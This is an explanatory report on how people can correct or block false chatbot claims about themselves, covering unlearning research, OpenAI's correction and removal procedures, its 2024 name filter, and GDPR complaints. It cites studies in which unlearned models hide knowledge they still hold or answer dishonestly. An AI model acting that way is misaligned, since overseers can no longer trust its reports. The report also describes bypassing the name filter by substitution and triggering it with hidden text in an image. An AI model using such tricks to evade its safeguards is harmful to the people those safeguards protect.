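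Researchers have started to treat this as a failure. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that when a method is judged only by whether the old answer disappears, the model can invent a new answer or refuse to answer while still holding the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that every existing method it tested failed at least one measure of honesty, though its questions were about hazardous science, not people. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compared answers about one personal detail of a fictional author. Some models still gave the detail after unlearning. With an incomplete version of the paper's method, the model gave a false detail, and with the complete version it said it was uncertain.

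A clear admission of ignorance would help the councillor, but one example about one invented author is weak evidence. These studies also rarely separate harmless errors from accusations, so they can't show whether unlearning makes a false accusation more or less likely.

### Removing data does not control the answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that people expect unlearning to do two things. Removal takes the influence of certain data out of the model, while suppression stops certain content from appearing in its answers. A suppressed claim can remain in the model's weights, and a model can still produce a claim after the data behind it has been removed, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. An image generator trained without any unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse could still draw something very like him, apparently because its training data included people's holiday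 photographs.

The same could happen with the resignation. A model not trained on the faulty article would still have been trained on text about other trustees who resigned over missing money. If a resident asked, "Didn't she resign over missing money?", it might agree because the story sounds typical. However thoroughly the developer removes the claim from the weights, a user can also bring it back by mentioning it in the conversation, and a search tool can do so by retrieving the newspaper article.

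Yoon and colleagues' 2026 paper comes closest to a reply. They agree that a retrained model can invent things and repeat information from other sources, but they consider this a separate problem. In their view, unlearning is meant only to remove all influence of certain data, and a developer who wants the model to refuse or to be accurate should use another method and call it something else.

This clarifies the terms but largely concedes the criticism. Someone who objects to a company using their data may care about removal for its own sake, and some legal rights to erasure concern removal itself. The councillor mainly cares about what residents read, so suppression would be enough for her if it worked reliably, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that any method can guarantee that.

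### Which false claims can unlearning reach?

Unlearning is best suited to a false claim that a model has memorised from many copies. Editing looks like the most promising method because it can replace the claim with the truth instead of only removing it. The developer still needs proof of what is true, and has to check that the model gives the corrected answer when users word the question differently.

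A claim the model invented can't be removed in the same way as one it learned from a document, because no document contains it. If a chatbot falsely says that a councillor went bankrupt, the developer could train it to stop saying so, but the model might then invent a lawsuit. Training it to refuse all questions about her life before politics would work better, though that is abstention applied to one person.

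When a false claim comes from conflation, the material the model would have to forget is often true. Making a model forget the bribery scandal would also have removed the facts that did the whistleblower Brian Hood credit, so editing his role would make more sense. Misreading is even harder to fix by changing the trained model, because the error arises while the chatbot is writing its answer, as when it fetches an accurate report of the councillor's vote and reverses it.

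Deleting true facts could also make a chatbot invent more. In Braslavski and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote almost as many claims about rare subjects as about popular ones. Suppose a chatbot always makes ten claims about the councillor, four remembered from training and six invented. If unlearning removes two of the true ones, the answer will contain eight invented claims, a third more than before. If the chatbot still recognises her name after losing the facts, that familiarity would switch off its refusal to answer, as Anthropic described.

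*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) notes that few researchers have treated hallucinations as something to unlearn, and that gentle unlearning can lead a model to fill the gap with new fabrications. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) presents a method that compares a model's output with trusted evidence, traces unsupported passages to small parts of the model and edits those parts. The paper acknowledges that errors caused by missing knowledge or by retrieval may need correction instead. The method also depends on good evidence, so, like Hintsanen's filter, it would probably miss the resignation unless the developer already knew that the article was wrong.

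## What can the person described get corrected or blocked?

Developers can't yet reliably remove a false claim from a trained model, so the councillor's practical options are to change the sources a chatbot draws on or to get the company that runs it to block certain answers. She can ask the newspaper to correct its article, report the false answer to the company, ask the company to keep her personal data out of answers, or complain to a regulator.

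### Correcting the web page

If a chatbot is repeating the faulty article, the best first step is to ask the newspaper for a correction. That can reach every chatbot that searches the live web, while a request to OpenAI affects only OpenAI's products. But a correction won't stop a chatbot from inventing details or confusing the person with someone else.

How long this takes depends mostly on the newspaper. Once the page changes, chatbots may pick it up quickly, as they did within a day with Thomas Germain's hot dog article. However, a search engine may be slower to revisit an old page than to find a new one. The councillor should ask the newspaper to rewrite the false sentence, not just add a note at the end, because a chatbot that reads only an extract could miss the note. A dated statement on the charity's website that she stayed on as a trustee would give chatbots a second source.

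The error can return through copies on other sites, stored copies of the old page, or a model trained before the correction. If the newspaper refuses to change the article, a councillor in the EU can ask search engines to stop showing it to people who search for her name, a right that the EU's Court of Justice recognised in *Google Spain* (2014). But the article would stay online, and a chatbot could still find it by searching for the charity.

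### Reporting a false answer

OpenAI takes correction requests through an online privacy portal or by email. In OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company promises to consider them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Four Canadian privacy regulators, who investigated ChatGPT together and reported in May 2026, give a fuller account of what happens next. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI first checks that the information relates to the person asking and that ChatGPT really did get it wrong. It then decides case by case, and has three main tools:

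- Search: OpenAI can steer ChatGPT towards searching the web when somebody asks about the person, so that the answer draws on current pages.
- Blocking one detail: for public figures, OpenAI can keep a specific personal detail out of answers and leave the rest.
- Blocklist: if it can't correct the error, OpenAI can list the person's verified personal information and stop it from appearing in answers.

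Searching would also retrieve the faulty article, and the model could invent a bankruptcy again whenever search is off. Blocking one detail seems to suit the councillor better, if OpenAI counts a town councillor as a public figure.

The regulators found a gap in this procedure. OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, which it often can't do when the name is common. Chatbots are also most likely to mix up people who have common names, so this remedy may be least effective for that kind of error.

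OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 75,560 of them at least in part, with an average response time of under 72 hours, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). But the only reason it gives for denying requests is that it may be unable to verify an account, which suggests that many requests were about account details. The figures don't show how many people got ChatGPT to stop making a false claim about them.

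Corrections have also been unreliable at other companies. Google was still showing a similar overview about the Munich publishers after they complained, and Copilot's claims about Martin Bernklau returned within days of a fix.

### Asking OpenAI to remove personal data

OpenAI has a separate form for people who want it to stop showing information about them. Anyone can apply, with or without an account, if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date, according to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. Applicants must supply the personal details, links to the chats where they appeared, precise reasons for removing them, and proof of identity.

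The links could be a problem for the councillor, because only the resident who got the false answer has the chat.

She would also need good evidence, because OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and judges accuracy from what the applicant sends. A letter from the charity confirming that she never resigned would help a lot. To disprove the bankruptcy, she might need a search of the official insolvency register.

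OpenAI may refuse even a well-documented request. It weighs the applicant's privacy against free expression and the public interest, and no single factor is decisive. The factors include the person's public role, the age of the information and the harm it could do. For allegations of misconduct, OpenAI considers whether the information is accurate and up to date, and whether it reflects the outcome of any proceedings.

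A successful block applies to ChatGPT's answers, so it could cover a false claim whether ChatGPT invented it or found it on a web page. It does not affect other companies' chatbots, search engines or the page itself. It probably works better for a phone number or birth date than for an accusation, because a model can word a claim about missing money in dozens of ways, and a filter that looks for particular words would miss some.

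OpenAI also promises to filter an applicant's verified data out of future training, but this may cover little. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025), OpenAI told a complainant that it has no index of the people in its training data. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but couldn't find everything related to one person. The newspaper article about the councillor contains her name but no email address, so OpenAI might filter out her contact details and still train its next model on the article.

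### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It showed an error message and ended the chat. Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

The cause was a name filter, a rule outside the model that stops any answer containing a listed name. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, described it in an Atlantic article that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). ChatGPT sometimes stopped halfway through Zittrain's name, but it continued if the name included a middle initial or if the user told it to write "banana" instead. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use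 to build products. So an app built on the same model could still have made a false claim about a person on the list.

Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood, the Australian whistleblower whom ChatGPT had described as a criminal, and concluded that the other names were probably blocked because of similar errors. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this speculation. OpenAI then told Zittrain that it had blocked a tiny number of names because of privacy requests or to prevent persistent hallucinations. That broadly supports Ars Technica's conclusion, though OpenAI would not discuss individual cases other than Zittrain's.

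Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI spot-checked the names of a few professors around 2023, and something the checker saw led OpenAI to add his to its list of blocked names. Turley said OpenAI never contacted him about blocking his name. Mark Walters, who was suing OpenAI for defamation at the time, was not on the list. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days.

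A name filter is the only one of these remedies that stops every kind of false statement about a person, but it also blocks all true statements about them. ChatGPT could not tell a user that Hood had exposed the bribery scandal, the fact that cleared him. The filter also affected other people who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer.

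Other people could exploit the filter as well. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. In principle, a website's owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from summarising it.

If OpenAI put the councillor's name on such a list, residents would no longer read that she went bankrupt or resigned over missing money. They also couldn't find out how she voted on the playing field, and some might take the error message to mean she had something to hide.

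OpenAI told Zittrain in 2024 that it planned to build something more refined. The tool it described to the Canadian regulators for blocking single details seems to be part of that plan, but the regulators also describe the broader blocklist. The regulators did not report how many people are on the blocklist or whether ChatGPT still stops mid-name.

### What EU law promises

People in the EU have stronger rights on paper than the companies' forms suggest. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. It also gives people a right to rectification, which ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* summarises as a right to have inaccurate or outdated information updated or corrected. A separate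 right to erasure lets them ask a company to delete their data, with exceptions that include freedom of expression.

A company normally has one month to respond to such a request, or up to three if the request is complex. Anyone dissatisfied can complain to a national data protection authority for free, or have a non-profit group do it for them. The authority can order the company to correct or erase data, and can fine it. In principle, these powers cover a false answer from any of the four routes.

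These rights suit a customer database, where an employee can find a wrong birth date and correct it. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't "untrain" a model in this way. The Norwegian and Austrian complaints below concern whether the law requires more than a block.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had become known through a tragedy in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and that the case had shocked the country.

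None of this happened, but parts of the answer were true. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons. The age gap between two of them is close to the one in the answer, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Vienna-based privacy group noyb wrote on his behalf.

It is unclear where ChatGPT got the true details. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so the match could have been chance, as could the number of sons. Whatever the source, the right town and family would make the rest easier to believe for someone who knew Holmen. "Some think that there is no smoke without fire", Holmen said in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, adding that what scared him most was that somebody might believe the story.

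Holmen first complained to OpenAI, which replied with what noyb called a "template-answer". On 20 March 2025, noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false answer and fine-tune the model to be accurate about Holmen. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data in the meantime and to consider a fine. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was still reviewing his case and looking for ways to make its models more accurate.

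By then ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had added web search, and ChatGPT now looked him up when someone asked who he was. noyb welcomed this in *AI hallucinations* (2025) but argued that the false information might still be in the model. That is hard to check. If ChatGPT had made up the story on the spot, there may never have been a stored version to delete, but the model could make up another when search is off. The original conversation also remained available at its link.

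Holmen's complaint made news around the world, so a chatbot that searches for him now will find many pages that mention the killings, nearly all of which explain that the claim was false. A model that reads those pages properly won't repeat the claim as fact. But Holmen had almost no public record before, and most of the one he has now is about a murder he didn't commit.

The complaint was still pending on 24 November 2026, 20 months after it was filed, according to noyb's case log, where the latest entry was from June 2025. The group had named OpenAI's American company in the complaint, hoping to keep the case in Norway. It argued that the Dublin office, with only 22 employees listed on LinkedIn, was mainly a sales operation and had no real power over the model. Ireland's authority nevertheless took over as lead regulator.

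### A birth date that OpenAI would not correct

An earlier complaint by noyb concerned a much less serious error. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. Schrems asked OpenAI to stop this, and the company replied that it could not. According to noyb, OpenAI could only block data on certain prompts, which would leave the false date in the system.

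noyb complained to the Austrian authority on 29 April 2024. That June, OpenAI replied to Schrems's request for his data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaints unit in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in late 2025.

OpenAI's newer tool for blocking individual details could probably keep a public figure's birth date out of ChatGPT's answers without hiding everything else. The tool would not satisfy noyb, which argues that a company can't just hide false data from users and keep processing it internally.

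Regulators are slow partly because they have so much to do. Contacts to Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose by 45% in 2025, largely because people now use chatbots to write their complaints, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. The Irish case about access to training data took 19 months from complaint to closure. The Commission treated the complaint as withdrawn after the complainant, who had earlier said they were still dissatisfied, did not reply to a letter.

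Models change faster than regulators can investigate them. The Canadian regulators examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but OpenAI had retired both before the findings were published. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete their data. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised further changes, and the federal regulator declared the matter conditionally resolved. Rulings like this can improve a company's procedures, but they come too late to help a candidate whose election is next month.

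### Does a model contain personal data?

European regulators disagree about whether the rights to correction and erasure apply to the model itself or only to its output. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical relationships, so the model holds no record that identifies anyone. On this view, the councillor could demand correction of a chatbot's answer about her, but not of the model's weights. OpenAI made a similar argument to the Canadian regulators.

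The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious position that December in Opinion 28/2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chances of extracting personal data about people in the training text, and of getting such data through ordinary questions, are both insignificant. Authorities have to judge each model separately, considering the methods someone could reasonably be expected to use.

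The Board's test fits the evidence better. Models can state true facts about well-known people from memory, and if a simple question brings out such a fact, it matters little to the person whether the weights store it as a sentence or as a pattern. But the councillor appears on only five pages, so a model may hold nothing recoverable about her. She could then have a right against a model that contains other people's personal data but not hers.

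The dispute over what is in the weights matters less when the claim is invented. A false bankruptcy was never in the training text, so on either view there is no stored item to erase. But the model's answer is still a statement about an identifiable woman, and the Hamburg authority agrees that her rights cover answers. She could ask OpenAI to stop the model from making the claim without proving what is in the weights.

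Whether the model itself contains personal data, or only its answers do, matters more when the model has memorised the claim. If the model contains personal data, blocking the claim in ChatGPT's answers may not be enough, because the same model can repeat it in another company's app. A regulator that accepted this view could demand retraining or editing, although unlearning experiments suggest that traces might survive anything short of retraining. If only the answers count as personal data, a reliable block could be a complete remedy.

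### Who decides what the public can read?

A councillor who really had taken money from a charity could use the same forms. She has a strong reason to apply, while the residents who would lose the information don't know about her request and can't object. OpenAI would have to decide between her account and a newspaper's without being able to investigate either.

How much the public loses when a company blocks a claim about someone depends on where the claim came from. If ChatGPT says a woman went bankrupt and no page mentions a bankruptcy, blocking the claim hides no one's reporting, so the company should need little evidence from her once its own search finds no source. If ChatGPT attributes a namesake's fraud conviction to her, it should still be able to report the conviction when asked about the namesake, which is a reason to fix the mix-up instead of blocking the name or the court report.

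The resignation is the hard case because a newspaper reported it, so her word alone should not be enough for a block. A letter from the charity denying the report should be enough, especially if the newspaper has seen the letter and cannot defend its story. Until someone settles the facts, ChatGPT could mention the report only to users who ask about it, and include the charity's denial.

Zittrain wants companies to disclose how they intervene in their models' answers, since these decisions can involve social and moral judgements. A precedent is Lumen, a Harvard database that records legal demands to remove material from Google's search results. Understandably, it does not yet cover privacy requests to Google. A public entry saying that the councillor had asked OpenAI to remove a claim about missing charity money would repeat the accusation to anyone who looked her up, and chatbots could find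 it too. A company could instead publish how many accusations it blocks, grouped by the kind of claim and the evidence it accepted, and let an independent auditor check a sample of the decisions in private.
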